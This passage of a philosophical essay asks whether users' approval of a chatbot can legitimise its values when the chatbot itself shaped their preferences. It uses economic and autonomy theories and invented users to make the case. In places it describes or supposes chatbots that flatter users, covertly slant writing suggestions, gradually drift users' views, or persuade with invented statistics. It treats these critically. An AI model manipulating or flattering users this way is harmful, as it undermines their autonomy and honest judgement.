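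Cost limits advertising, but it may not limit AI models in the same way. The candle company wouldn't have run a campaign that cost more than £30, because it would have lost money. A provider has to produce the chatbot's answers anyway, and slanting them adds little expense, though it loses some users' goodwill. This removes one objection to advertising, that it wastes resources, but it also means that even a very small influence can be worth having.

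Galbraith's argument fits advertising better than it fits AI in one respect. The candle company advertises to make people want its candles, but a chatbot that changes someone's politics doesn't necessarily make her want the chatbot. His charge of circularity applies to a model only if the model changes the standards by which its users judge models, and there is still little evidence that this happens.

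Stigler and Becker also suggest a more innocent reason why people might grow fond of a model. They argue that someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so she gets more from each hour of listening even though her tastes haven't changed. A user may similarly learn how to ask a chatbot for what she needs. Her growing satisfaction would then be evidence that the chatbot serves her, although she might have learned to use a rival just as well. Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the opposite case, in which each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a user needed more and more reassurance from a chatbot to feel the same comfort, her increasing use would be a bad sign, even though it would look to the provider like loyalty.

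An AI model may be more like Hayek's literature teacher than an advertiser. A teacher also gives advice, answers questions and shapes the tastes of people who trust her, and most parents are glad that she does. But parents, inspectors and examiners, whose values she didn't shape, also judge her work, so she isn't judged only by whether her pupils want more lessons. An AI provider that answers only to its own users has no such outside judges.

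## Judging outcomes when preferences change with what people choose

Galbraith and Hayek argued about wants that producers create. The problem is more general, because whenever people's wants depend on what they already have, almost any outcome may look good to the people living with it. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging outcomes by such preferences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's length. He thinks economists kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want. But a rod that changes length can still be useful if we know how it changes, so he looks for a rule for how preferences change.

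He starts from what a person already consumes. An option "induces" the preferences that she would settle into after living with it for long enough. In his simplest model this takes one period, so her preferences today depend only on what she had yesterday. In an improvement sequence, she prefers each new option to the previous one, judging by the preferences that the previous one induced, so she never has to compare the last option with the first.

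### Two options and two patterns

Suppose there are two chatbots, a blunt one (A) and a gentle one (B), and using either makes people want the other. After a few months with A, a user wants something kinder and switches to B. A few months later, she finds B bland and switches back. Each switch is an improvement by the preferences she has when she makes it, but she ends up where she started. We can't rank the chatbots by these improvements, because each would rank above the other.

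*The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (von Weizsäcker, 2017) uses the Grimm brothers' tale of Hans in Luck to illustrate the problem. Hans trades away a lump of gold in a series of swaps, each of which pleases him, until he has nothing. If he would then accept another lump of gold as a gift, he could repeat the cycle.

Suppose instead that using either chatbot, A or B, makes people prefer it to the other. Users then don't want to switch, so they don't go back and forth between the two. But the chatbot a user ends up with depends on the one she started with, so her contentment can't show which is better.

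Von Weizsäcker thinks that people generally favour what they have. He calls such preferences "adaptive", a word Jon Elster uses for something narrower, but he also uses a clearer term, "preference conservatism". He defines it to mean that someone who prefers B to A while living with A will still prefer B once she is living with B. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. People can therefore want to leave what they have, but getting used to an option never makes them rank it lower. Fixed preferences also meet the definition, because getting used to something doesn't change them.

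There is decent evidence that people tend towards preference conservatism. They form habits, stay with defaults and find it hard to switch. Von Weizsäcker goes further and treats the success of western societies over several centuries as a kind of proof, arguing that people who regularly regretted changes would have stopped making them. Christoph Vanberg objects in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014) that similar arguments from the stability of behaviour and institutions show at most that people don't have the opposite tendency. Other theories of how preferences change could explain the same facts.

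### From small steps to a ranking

When people favour whichever of two outcomes they already have, the outcomes seem impossible to rank. Von Weizsäcker proposes ranking them by asking whether someone could get from one to the other in small steps, each of which she would welcome.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Chatbots vary in gentleness from 0 (A) to 10 (B). Each extra point of gentleness is worth 2 to our user, but she dislikes sudden change, and a change of *d* points costs her *d*² until she gets used to it. The value to her of moving *d* points towards B is therefore

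2*d* − *d*²

Jumping straight from A to B would be worth 20 − 100 = −80, so she refuses. Jumping from B to A would be worth −20 − 100 = −120, so she would refuse that too. But a single point towards B is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and she accepts it. Once she is used to the new level she will accept another point, and ten such steps take her to B. Any step back towards A, however small, would be a loss. There is an improvement sequence from A to B and none from B to A, and in this sense B is better.

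His first theorem shows that this kind of comparison can't contradict itself. If people have conservative preferences, and some technical conditions hold, no improvement sequence ever returns to its starting point. The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case where we can score a person's satisfaction on a single scale and any option scores highest with someone who is used to it. For a sequence from A to B to C,

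score of A when used to A < score of B when used to A ≤ score of B when used to B < score of C when used to B ≤ …

Each move raises her score, and getting used to the new option either raises it further or leaves it unchanged. She can't return to A, because A scores lower than everything that came later.

The second theorem runs in the other direction. Suppose that no improvement sequence goes in a circle, and that what a person ends up buying with a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes she started with. Then her preferences must be conservative, and there is a fixed function *V* such that

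*V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*

Her tastes change as she moves, but *V*'s ranking of outcomes doesn't, so *V* can serve as the fixed measure that economists thought they had lost. In the chatbot example, *V* rises with gentleness. To treat *V* as a measure of how well off she is, von Weizsäcker adds an assumption, called the Improvement Axiom, that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay where they are, even though they know their wants will change on the way.

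The conditions for this result fit chatbots poorly. Both theorems assume that options vary continuously, like quantities of bread and wine, so a small step is always possible, but users choose among a handful of products. Von Weizsäcker shows that with three separate options, people can have conservative preferences and still cycle back to the option they started with.

| Option she is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
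|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

If A, B and C are chatbots, she moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and after every move she still prefers the new chatbot to the one she left. A provider could survey its new users and find that they are all glad they switched, but that wouldn't show whether its model is better than its rivals'.

The second theorem also doesn't cover cases where people's starting point determines where they end up, as with the chatbot that came with someone's phone. Von Weizsäcker later says he can construct *V* for such cases, at least when there are only two goods. In such cases, a person can settle on an option that is better than anything nearby but not the best she could afford. He suspects that whole countries do this. The British, Germans and Swiss pay for health care in different ways, and each nation strongly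 prefers its own system. If one of the three systems is best, the other two countries could do better by adopting it, but he doubts that either would vote to switch.

### Preference entrepreneurs

A third theorem extends the argument from individuals to a society's projects, such as a new bridge or product. Under suitable conditions, preference conservatism ensures that people who approve of a project beforehand will also approve of it afterwards, unless they were mistaken about its effects. But some projects would win people over if they went ahead, even though most people would reject them in advance. Von Weizsäcker argues that a society that decided everything by majority vote would never try these projects and would stagnate.

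Markets avoid this because a company doesn't need the public's permission to launch a product. Von Weizsäcker calls people "preference entrepreneurs" when they launch something most of the public would have rejected, expecting tastes to change once it exists. His main example is Steve Jobs. Customers show their approval afterwards by buying the product in large numbers.

An AI provider could describe itself in the same way. Suppose most people say they would hate a chatbot that comments on their life choices without being asked. A company releases one anyway, and a year later its users don't want to give it up. We shouldn't dismiss their approval just because it came late, since people often misjudge things they haven't tried. A rule that counted only the preferences people had beforehand would have blocked many products that people are glad to have.

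But the more conservative people's preferences are, the less their later approval proves. A company could win that approval by moving everyone from the blunt chatbot to the gentle one, or by doing the reverse. Later approval does rule out the many products that people still dislike after a long trial, but it can't show which of the remaining products are better.

Buyers of a new phone could also judge it by whether it helped them find their way home, a standard that didn't come from using the phone. Users can judge a chatbot's coding in much the same way. They would find it harder to judge its candour or politics this way if a year of use had changed their preferences about either.

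Von Weizsäcker accepts only some changes of taste. He rejects the older view that people's true tastes are the ones they had before seeing an advertisement, and asks why a new product may legitimately change tastes if an advertisement may not. He suggests that advertising is illegitimate when it keeps people at an inferior resting point that they would otherwise have left or avoided. His example is cigarette advertising, because a smoker may need outside help to reach a life without cigarettes that she would then prefer. Whether a chatbot keeps people at an inferior resting point is the right kind of question to ask, but answering it requires knowing which resting point is inferior, and nobody has measured *V* for chatbots.

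He adds in the later paper that influences on people's preferences are legitimate only if they compete with each other. Most chatbots would pass this test, since their users also read the news and talk to friends. Passing is less reassuring if the major models share a slant. He also treats widespread regret as a warning sign. If many people regret what they bought from a door-to-door salesman, he says, the law might give buyers a right to return it. But a user whose tastes have adjusted to her chatbot has nothing to regret, so regret wouldn't reveal the problem.

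### What a ranking would license

Christoph Vanberg doubts that we should want a function like *V*. In the example, *V* ranks the gentle chatbot above the blunt one, although a user of the blunt one would refuse to switch. An economist who took *V* as her true interest could recommend forcing her to switch, as parents make a child practise the piano. This would be a strange result, since von Weizsäcker set out to respect individual choice. A defender could answer that *V* justifies offering her the ten small steps but not imposing the jump. But then her acceptance of each step justifies it, and *V* adds nothing to that justification.

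Vanberg also challenges the Improvement Axiom. The axiom is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol or tobacco. A drinker may prefer each small increase to what she was used to, yet she might not have chosen the whole path if she had seen it at the start.

The same problem could arise with software updates if a provider released a slightly more flattering version of its chatbot every month. Users would like each version a little better than the last, but they would have refused the final version if it had been offered at the start. The updates form an improvement sequence, so by von Weizsäcker's standard the flattering chatbot is better than the candid one it replaced. If the provider had made the whole change overnight, users would have objected and it would not have counted as an improvement. The standard therefore favours the gradual change, even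 though it is harder for users to notice and resist. This seems to be the strongest reason not to judge AI models by *V*.

Another economist named Vanberg, Viktor Vanberg (2014), objects in *Evolving Preferences and Welfare Economics* to basing welfare theory on utilities at all. He distinguishes two ways of taking individuals seriously. Utility individualism judges an outcome by how well it satisfies each person's preferences, whether or not she chose it. Viktor Vanberg complains that this reduces people to measuring points, from which an economist collects data and then works out what is best. Choice individualism counts what people actually choose. Under choice individualism, changing preferences pose no special problem, because people can only choose with the preferences they have at the time.

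Von Weizsäcker is drawn to both. He takes the choice individualist's position when he compares consumers to voters, whose ballots count whatever caused them to vote as they did. But as Christoph Vanberg points out, a choice individualist doesn't need a correct ranking of options, and it doesn't matter to her whether preferences are conservative.

### One user judged by several standards

Economists have proposed several other ways to judge outcomes when preferences change, and one case shows how they differ. Helen used to choose a chatbot that told her when she was wrong. She had tried its rival and rejected it because it usually took the user's side. Then her employer gave its staff only the rival, which has told her nothing false. A year later, she can use either one. She picks the rival and finds her old chatbot needlessly harsh.

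Under von Weizsäcker's theory, her preferences before and after aren't enough to settle her case, because she favoured each chatbot when she was used to it. The answer depends on whether she would have accepted a series of small steps from one to the other.

One alternative is to look for Helen's "purified" preferences, the ones she would have without mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler described these in 2003 as what people would choose with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control". This works well for errors of fact. If Helen preferred the rival because she wrongly believed that its advice had mended her friendships, we could set that preference aside. But she and her former self may agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much candour is worth. Correcting their mistakes would then leave two well-informed Helens, one who wants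 candour and one who wants support. Choosing between them raises the same problem as Carroll and colleagues' training objectives, and there may be no underlying set of true preferences to find.

Economists' methods for finding purified preferences can make this worse. One is to wait until people have gained experience and see which choice they settle on. This is sensible for a savings plan, since experience corrects mistakes. In Helen's case, it would mean treating the year in which the rival changed her as a year of learning, and so judging the rival better.

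Another group of economists, including Richard Layard, would measure happiness instead. Their measure has the advantage of not depending on which chatbot Helen ranks first. If she were asked how satisfied she is with her life, her answer might count against the chatbot she chose. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, for example, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. But people's reports of their happiness depend heavily on their latest feelings, so a chatbot that reassured Helen just before she filled in the survey could raise her score. People also want things other than happiness. Helen's former self might have accepted some discomfort to know when she was wrong.

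In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden judges outcomes by people's opportunities instead of by how well their preferences are satisfied. He thinks people benefit from being able to get whatever they might come to want, so economists don't need to predict or approve of their wants. Helen's employer limited her opportunities when it offered only one chatbot. Now she has both and can switch at any time, so by this standard she is better off, whichever she uses. Critics reply that having more options isn't always better, because people who face too many may fall back on whatever comes first, and some would rather have fewer temptations. Sugden also describes autonomy as a person's identification with her own past, present and future actions. Whether Helen fits that description is hard to say, because she stands by her present choice but no longer by her earlier one.

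Viktor Vanberg would respect Helen's choice if it is voluntary and informed. Other people may give her information that would help her choose better, but they may not overrule her. She is choosing freely now, but to make her choice informed, someone should at least tell her that the rival tends to take her side and that using it for a year may have changed what she wants. If she still picks it, others should accept her choice.

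Both standards support Helen's freedom to use the rival, and taking that freedom away would be hard to justify. But neither standard makes her preference evidence that the rival has better values.

### Whether information is enough

An experiment on end-of-life care suggests that informing people may achieve less than Viktor Vanberg's standard requires. In a 2013 study in *Health Affairs*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to fill in a form about the treatment they wanted near death. The options were comfort care, which concentrates on relieving pain, and life extension, which involves unpleasant measures such as a ventilator or a feeding tube. Some patients received a form with comfort care already ticked, others one with life extension ticked, and the rest one with neither.

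When comfort care was the default, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 43% when life extension was the default. The researchers then told everyone that they had assigned the forms at random, explained how defaults affect choices, and let them choose again, but only two of the 132 patients changed their minds.

If each group had about 44 patients, roughly 15 would have had to change their minds to close the gap between the two defaults. So for a substantial number of patients, a randomly assigned default had determined a choice about their own death, and learning this did not change their minds. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similarly large effect among Chinese cancer patients: 66.0% chose life extension when it was the default, and 32.6% chose it when comfort care was the default. It concluded that these patients had no strong preferences about such treatment.

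This shows that people can be free to choose, know what influenced them, and still end up with different answers because of that influence. Preference conservatism would lead us to expect this, since whichever option a patient had picked would have started to look better to her. The patients who kept their answers weren't necessarily unreasonable, because there are good reasons for both options and someone who was almost indifferent has little reason to change.

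Helen has spent a year with the rival, much longer than a few minutes with a form. That time may have taught her something useful about it, but it has also given the influence longer to affect her. Telling her about the influence now would probably not change her choice. The warnings about biased writing assistants support this, since they failed to protect people's attitudes.

### Freedom in how preferences form

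These limits have led some economists to ask for more than options and information. They build on Amartya Sen's distinction between opportunity freedom, which is the ability to get what one wants, and process freedom, which concerns how a person comes to decide, including whether other people interfere. Jean Drèze and Sen wrote in 2002 that people also need the "freedom and power to question and reassess the prevailing norms and values". On this view, a preference carries more weight if the person who holds it had a fair chance to examine it while it was forming.

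Von Weizsäcker's demand for competing influences partly addresses this. Rival influences give people something to compare, but people also need the time and skill to compare them. Someone who hears ten conflicting chatbots and goes along with the most recent one has little control over what she comes to want, despite the competition.

Helen does badly by this standard. She never decided to care less about candour. She used what her employer provided, her tastes shifted, and she noticed only when she found her old chatbot unpleasant. Her choice still counts for something, since she knows both products and nobody is forcing her. But it counts for less than it would if she had used the two side by side, noticed herself coming to prefer the gentler one, and concluded that she had been too hard on herself.

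The standard is also less paternalistic than it may sound, because it doesn't favour either chatbot. If Helen thought the matter over and kept the rival, her preference would carry more weight than it does now. John Stuart Mill argued along these lines that nobody else can do this thinking for a person, because her judgement improves only with use.

The standard lacks a clear threshold. Nobody examines all their preferences, and Helen probably never examined her original taste for candour either. Reflecting now is also a weaker check than reflecting during the year would have been, because she has to judge the change by the tastes it produced. She may also do this thinking in conversation with the rival, which usually takes her side.

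## When influence takes away the authority of a choice

Even if economists could show that the rival chatbot was better for Helen, that wouldn't show she had authorised its values. If someone forged her signature on the best available pension plan, she would be better off, but she wouldn't have agreed to it. Supporters of user choice want it to make a model's values legitimate as well as good for users, so that even people who dislike those values have a reason to accept them. A model's influence on its users could undermine that legitimacy even without harming them.

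In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argues that a state that coerces people, and insists that they would be wrong to resist, owes each of them a justification. It can't simply point to its power, which is what it has to justify, or to a lack of complaints, since coercion can train people to accept it. Williams therefore endorses the principle that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle, after a tradition in German social thought.

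An AI provider doesn't normally coerce its customers, and someone who likes a chatbot and pays for it doesn't need a theory of legitimacy. The principle applies, at least by analogy, when a person objects to a model's values and the provider replies that users chose them. The objector might be someone who didn't choose the model, such as a patient whose doctor consults it or a job applicant whose letter it ranks. The provider then uses its customers' acceptance to justify what the model does to other people, and that justification is weaker if the model caused the acceptance.

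### What it takes to produce acceptance

Williams thought the principle was sound but hard to apply, because we have to decide what "produced by" means. He worked on this problem in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he imagines two groups with unequal power that both sincerely believe a story about why the inequality is just. If the weaker group believes the story mainly because of the stronger group's power, its belief doesn't justify the inequality.

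He saw two difficulties. The first is that critics often notice that a belief suits the powerful and assume that the powerful caused it, which is what they need to show. A provider whose users agree with its model may have attracted people who already agreed. The second is that a belief can have a suspicious origin and still be true, as when children learn that Paris is the capital of France because adults make them go to school. Persuading someone with good arguments is also a use of power, and Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction", so we can't solve this by counting only beliefs that people reached free of anyone's power.

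His solution is to ask whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose the weaker group realises that it believes the arrangement is just only because members of the stronger group taught it so. The teachers get their authority from the arrangement, so they deserve to be believed only if the arrangement is just, which is what they were supposed to establish. They would also have believed and taught the same thing if it were false, because it benefits them. The weaker group then has no reason left to hold the belief. Geography passes this test because teachers have no obvious motive for teaching it unless it is probably true, and pupils can find out where Paris is in other ways.

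By this reasoning, a critic who says that a model caused its users to accept it must show four things beyond their agreement with it. First, the users would have judged the model differently without its influence. Second, that influence affected the standard by which they judge models. Third, they have no independent way to check the quality they are judging. Users can check a model's coding independently, but they may not be able to check its candour. Fourth, the provider gains from their acceptance, as it nearly always does if it sells subscriptions. Nobody has shown that all four conditions hold together for any real model.

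People also have to answer Williams's question from some point of view. If they rely on all their current beliefs, they will keep almost all of them, and if they adopt an outsider's beliefs, they learn only whether the outsider agrees with them. Williams therefore imagines people starting from what they believe now and revising it step by step, as the pupils did.

### Three people who changed their minds

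Philosophers have proposed several other tests of whether a preference is really a person's own. Three invented users, Ruth, Omar and Grace, show how the tests differ. All three used to support the death penalty and now oppose it.

- Ruth wrote an essay with an assistant whose suggestions favoured abolition. Like most participants in the experiments on writing assistants, she noticed nothing.
- Omar asked a chatbot for the best evidence against the death penalty. He checked its main claims elsewhere and found them accurate.
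- Grace never asked about the subject. She used one chatbot for years, for recipes, work and family quarrels, and gradually picked up its habit of explaining bad behaviour by people's circumstances.

Grace's case is the most speculative because no study has followed users long enough to show such a drift. All three people now prefer a chatbot that shares their view of punishment, and its provider counts each of them as approving of the chatbot's values.

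### Wants that fit what is available

Jon Elster's test concerns how a preference forms. In the fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thinks this only because he can't have them, but someone who looked only at his wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice when those wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". He calls wants that people have adjusted to fit their options "adaptive preferences".

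Ruth, Omar and Grace don't resemble the fox, since nothing kept them from other chatbots or opinions. Helen comes closer, because her employer offered only one chatbot and she came to dislike the one she couldn't have. But Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, treats sour grapes as one example of a wider failure of autonomy. He compares autonomy in what people want to good judgement in what they believe, which is the ability to weigh a lot of untidy evidence without giving any part of it too much importance. He admits that he can't define autonomy, and he calls his own explanation, that autonomous preferences are those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped, "singularly unhelpful". He improves on it by listing such processes, including adapting to what is possible, to what other people do or to what one has done in the past, and the urge to be different from all of these.

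Omar passes because he weighed evidence. Grace seems to fail because she came to think like her chatbot largely through familiarity. Ruth's result depends on why she changed her mind, which the experiments couldn't establish. If she changed it to escape the discomfort of having written something she didn't believe, she fails, because Elster says this process doesn't tend to produce autonomous preferences. If she was convinced by an argument that was new to her, she is more like Omar, although the assistant chose which arguments she considered.

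Elster's list also conflicts with von Weizsäcker's view that people's tendency to favour what they already have makes it possible to rank outcomes. For Elster, a preference that someone holds out of habit is less her own.

He still accepts consumer sovereignty where a consumer's options differ only in how they affect that consumer. In politics, where one person's choice affects others, those others may object if defective preferences decide the outcome. On this view, Ruth may use whatever assistant she likes for her own essays, however she came to like it. But if demand from users like Ruth sets the values of a model that also ranks job applications, the applicants may reasonably ask where that demand came from.

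### Wanting what one wants to want

Harry Frankfurt thought that the origin of a preference didn't matter. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he explains that people can stand back from their desires and accept or reject them. He imagines feeling a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The impulse horrifies him and gives him not even a weak reason to act. A desire becomes a person's own when he identifies with it, which means accepting it as expressing what he really wants. He is free when he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by and feels no conflict about it. Frankfurt says that what counts is how we manage ourselves now, "not the story of how we came to be" in our present situation. Someone could fully accept desires that came from outside causes or even pure chance.

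Ruth, Omar and Grace all pass Frankfurt's test if they are at peace with their new opinion. But a man who talks to a flattering chatbot every night and wishes he could stop fails it, even though providers would like to count his choice. Frankfurt says that a desire someone has rejected but can't resist rules him like a tyrant, without legitimate authority.

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agreed that people must identify with what motivates them, but added that the process of identification must also meet certain conditions. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his requirement that no influence make this process "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis presumably violates this requirement, but a decent education doesn't. Omar easily meets it. Ruth may approve of her new opinion only because the assistant never suggested the arguments against it, and Grace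 judges her opinions with habits of thought that she got from the chatbot. To apply the requirement to Ruth and Grace, we would already need to know whether those influences were alien, which is what we wanted it to tell us. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still aren't autonomous.

### Whether the person would have resisted

John Christman made the history of a preference central to whether it is a person's own. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes his conditions. A desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she been paying attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

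*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) addresses people conditioned so thoroughly that they are entirely happy with the result. For example, captors might train a woman to want whatever they tell her to want, and she might then build a life on their instructions without inner conflict. She could pass Frankfurt's test, but she fails Christman's if her training stops her from questioning it.

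Ruth's new opinion fails his test if she would have switched the software off had someone sat beside her and pointed out, suggestion by suggestion, that it had instructions to favour abolition. In experiments where researchers told participants about the bias, the participants kept their shifted attitudes. That doesn't settle the question, because a person can resent the way an assistant steered her and still find its argument convincing. Researchers would need to ask people whether they would have let the assistant steer them.

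Omar meets Christman's conditions, since he asked for the argument and followed it knowingly. With Grace, the answer may depend on when we ask. She might have been alarmed in her first year to learn that she was becoming more like her chatbot, but glad of it by the fifth. Carroll and colleagues had the same trouble deciding which version of Bob should judge the system that changed him. Christman's conditions apply to the period when the desire was developing, but for Grace that period lasted years, and her answer could have changed during it.

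On Christman's account, two people with the same history can also differ in whether their choices are autonomous, and he defends this. He replies that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who would freely want to form her choices that way. A woman who wants to eat less meat could tell her chatbot to slant its recipe suggestions towards vegetables and not to mention when it does so. The slant would influence her in the same way as a provider's hidden bias, but at her own request.

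### When influence is manipulation

Theories of manipulation focus on the method of influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) brings several of them together. Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to influences that work unconsciously, because people then can't correctly understand why they want what they want. Richard Thaler contrasts nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, with "sludge", which serves the influencer at other people's expense.

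On Colburn's view, the assistant plainly wronged Ruth. By Sunstein's definition, her case is borderline. She reflected on whether the suggestions were true and accepted some of them, but the assistant had picked most of the topics she reflected on. Thaler's distinction depends on whose interests the assistant served, which Ruth can't see.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation always makes people less free. Patricia Greenspan discusses Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to love the work. Only Tom's enthusiasm is fake; the boys know what whitewashing a fence involves, and they pick up his enthusiasm and come to value the job themselves. Greenspan questions whether this interferes with their freedom any more than ordinary contact with other people does. A chatbot might influence Grace in a similar way, by sounding warm about mercy and flat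 about punishment without telling her anything false.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general, permissible preference change and manipulation. They think we can tell these apart only if we know what people want their own preferences to be like. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a person's wish to be rid of their racist reactions. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. The second kind matters separately because a person may be glad to have become more patient but still object that a company made her so without asking. Franklin and colleagues favour influence that isn't manipulative, is meant to serve the person's interests and helps her towards her own goals.

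Since this standard already mentions manipulation, we can't use it to decide between Sunstein and Colburn. But it does give the people concerned a say. Omar's request shows that he was willing to hear a one-sided case. Ruth had no chance to agree or refuse. Grace might not mind growing more like something she talks to every day, just as husbands and wives often don't mind growing more like each other.

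A provider couldn't find this out from usage records alone. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without further assumptions, no one can infer from a person's behaviour both what she wants and how rationally she pursues it. The man who returns to his flattering chatbot every night would leave the same usage record whether he loves flattery and is acting sensibly or wants candour and is giving in to temptation.

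### Comparing the results

| Test | Ruth, who noticed nothing | Omar, who asked for evidence | Grace, who drifted for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams: would she give up the view if she understood its origin? | Passes if she finds the arguments good after hearing the other side | Passes | Fails if familiarity is all that supports her view |
| Elster: did an irrelevant process shape it? | Depends on why she changed her mind | Passes | Probably fails |
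| Frankfurt: does she accept it wholeheartedly? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dworkin: did she come to accept it independently? | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |
| Christman: would she have resisted the process? | Fails if she would have switched the assistant off | Passes | Depends on when we ask her |
| Colburn: could she tell what was influencing her? | Fails | Passes | Probably fails |
| Sunstein: did the influence engage her reflection? | Borderline | Passes | Borderline |
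| Franklin and colleagues: does she accept this way of changing? | Fails if she objects to hidden influence | Passes | Depends on her |

Omar passes every test, but only because the evidence was accurate. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbots that changed the most minds also made many false claims. If Omar's chatbot had invented its statistics and he hadn't checked them, he would still pass Frankfurt's test, because he would still have asked for the argument and would still hold his view wholeheartedly. But he would fail Williams's test, because he would presumably reconsider his view once he learned that the statistics were made up.

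Frankfurt's and Colburn's views differ most sharply on Ruth's case. Frankfurt was asking when people are free and responsible, and his view is attractive if we want to know whether Ruth should stand by her opinion and answer for it. But the provider wants to use her approval as evidence in its own favour, so it matters where her opinion came from. Similarly, a restaurant critic's praise counts for less if the restaurant paid for it, even if the critic is sincere.

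Williams's and Christman's tests can also give different results, though they look alike. The patients who kept their choices about end-of-life care after learning that the defaults had been assigned at random seem to have passed Williams's test. But some of them might have objected beforehand to a form that steered them, and their preferences would then fail Christman's test.

Grace's case is the hardest. Of the three, she is the most likely to have changed how she judges chatbots in general, and that change would make her approval circular. Yet nobody lied to her or hid instructions from her, and perhaps nobody intended to change her.

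### Everyone's values come from somewhere

Like Hayek, Christman accepts that no one is self-made, so an outside cause alone can't discredit a preference. Philosophers who study brainwashing face a similar problem. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that they mostly agree that a brainwashed person seems unfree but disagree about why. Some say he lacks ultimate control over his actions, others that the manipulation damaged his psychological capacities. Neither explanation distinguishes Ruth from Omar. If ultimate control means having made oneself from nothing, Omar lacks it too, and a few autocomplete suggestions didn't damage Ruth's psychological capacities.

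Williams's principle avoids the objection because it concerns one cause only, the influence of the party whose power is in question.

### Approval that the influence created

A thorough enough influence can also create the approval that was supposed to check it. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) argues that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination can shape those levels too. If Grace has to approve of her view of punishment, she may also have to approve of the standards she judges it by, and so on without end. Frankfurt once tried to stop this regress by saying that a person can commit himself decisively. Gary Watson called that arbitrary, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters) reports that Frankfurt conceded the idea was "terribly obscure".

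Christman's ban on anything that inhibits self-reflection helps, but someone has to decide what it covers. The chatbot would clearly have inhibited Grace's self-reflection if it had taught her that examining her motives was unhealthy, but it's less clear whether it did so if it only made her more forgiving, including towards itself. Asking whether a younger Grace would have resisted the change doesn't remove the difficulty, because other people had formed her character too.

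No test can establish what a person would want if nobody had influenced them. A more practical test is whether the same party shaped both the preference and the judgement used to approve it. Omar checked the chatbot's claims elsewhere, so he had some independent support for his conclusion. If Grace asked her chatbot whether it had changed her for the better, its answer would give her very little independent evidence.

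### The risk of paternalism

Strict tests of autonomy could be misused to override people's choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, people's autonomy normally protects them from others who would run their lives for their own good. An official who decided that Ruth's opinion wasn't her own might feel entitled to correct it. Some philosophers even deny that a person is autonomous if she freely puts herself under someone else's direction. According to the entry, this view risks reserving autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of.

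Demanding tests could also make legitimacy too hard to achieve. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the worry that political institutions could be legitimate only if citizens had more self-knowledge than most of them have. Likewise, if only the approval of fully self-aware users counted, hardly any AI model could earn it.

Elster considers a related objection, that people who want power would misuse any institution for removing bad preferences, and it would do more harm than the preferences themselves. He answers that censorship isn't the only remedy, because open discussion can also change what people want. But he worries that requiring people to take part would also be paternalistic, and that those who volunteer come disproportionately from privileged groups.

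The encyclopedia's distinction between basic and ideal autonomy answers much of this. Basic autonomy is the status of an adult who can speak and answer for herself, and nearly all adults have it. Few people, if any, achieve ideal autonomy, a life free of all manipulation and self-distortion. Ruth has basic autonomy whatever the assistant did to her, and she keeps her right to hold her opinion, argue for it and choose her own software. If her preference fails a test, only the provider loses anything, because it can no longer cite her approval with the same confidence. Similarly, when courts set aside a contract that one side obtained by undue influence, they don't declare the other person unfit to sign contracts. A provider's failure to win legitimate approval also doesn't entitle a government to choose Ruth's chatbot for her.

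### Legitimacy in degrees

Legitimacy can be a matter of degree. Williams thought the considerations supporting it come in degrees, and that a sharp line between legitimate and illegitimate states is artificial, though we need one for certain purposes. People also have the good judgement Elster describes to different degrees, and they can be autonomous in some matters but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smokers who run their own lives well but can't control their smoking. Similarly, Grace's choice could carry full weight as a verdict on her chatbot's price and coding, but much less on its outlook.

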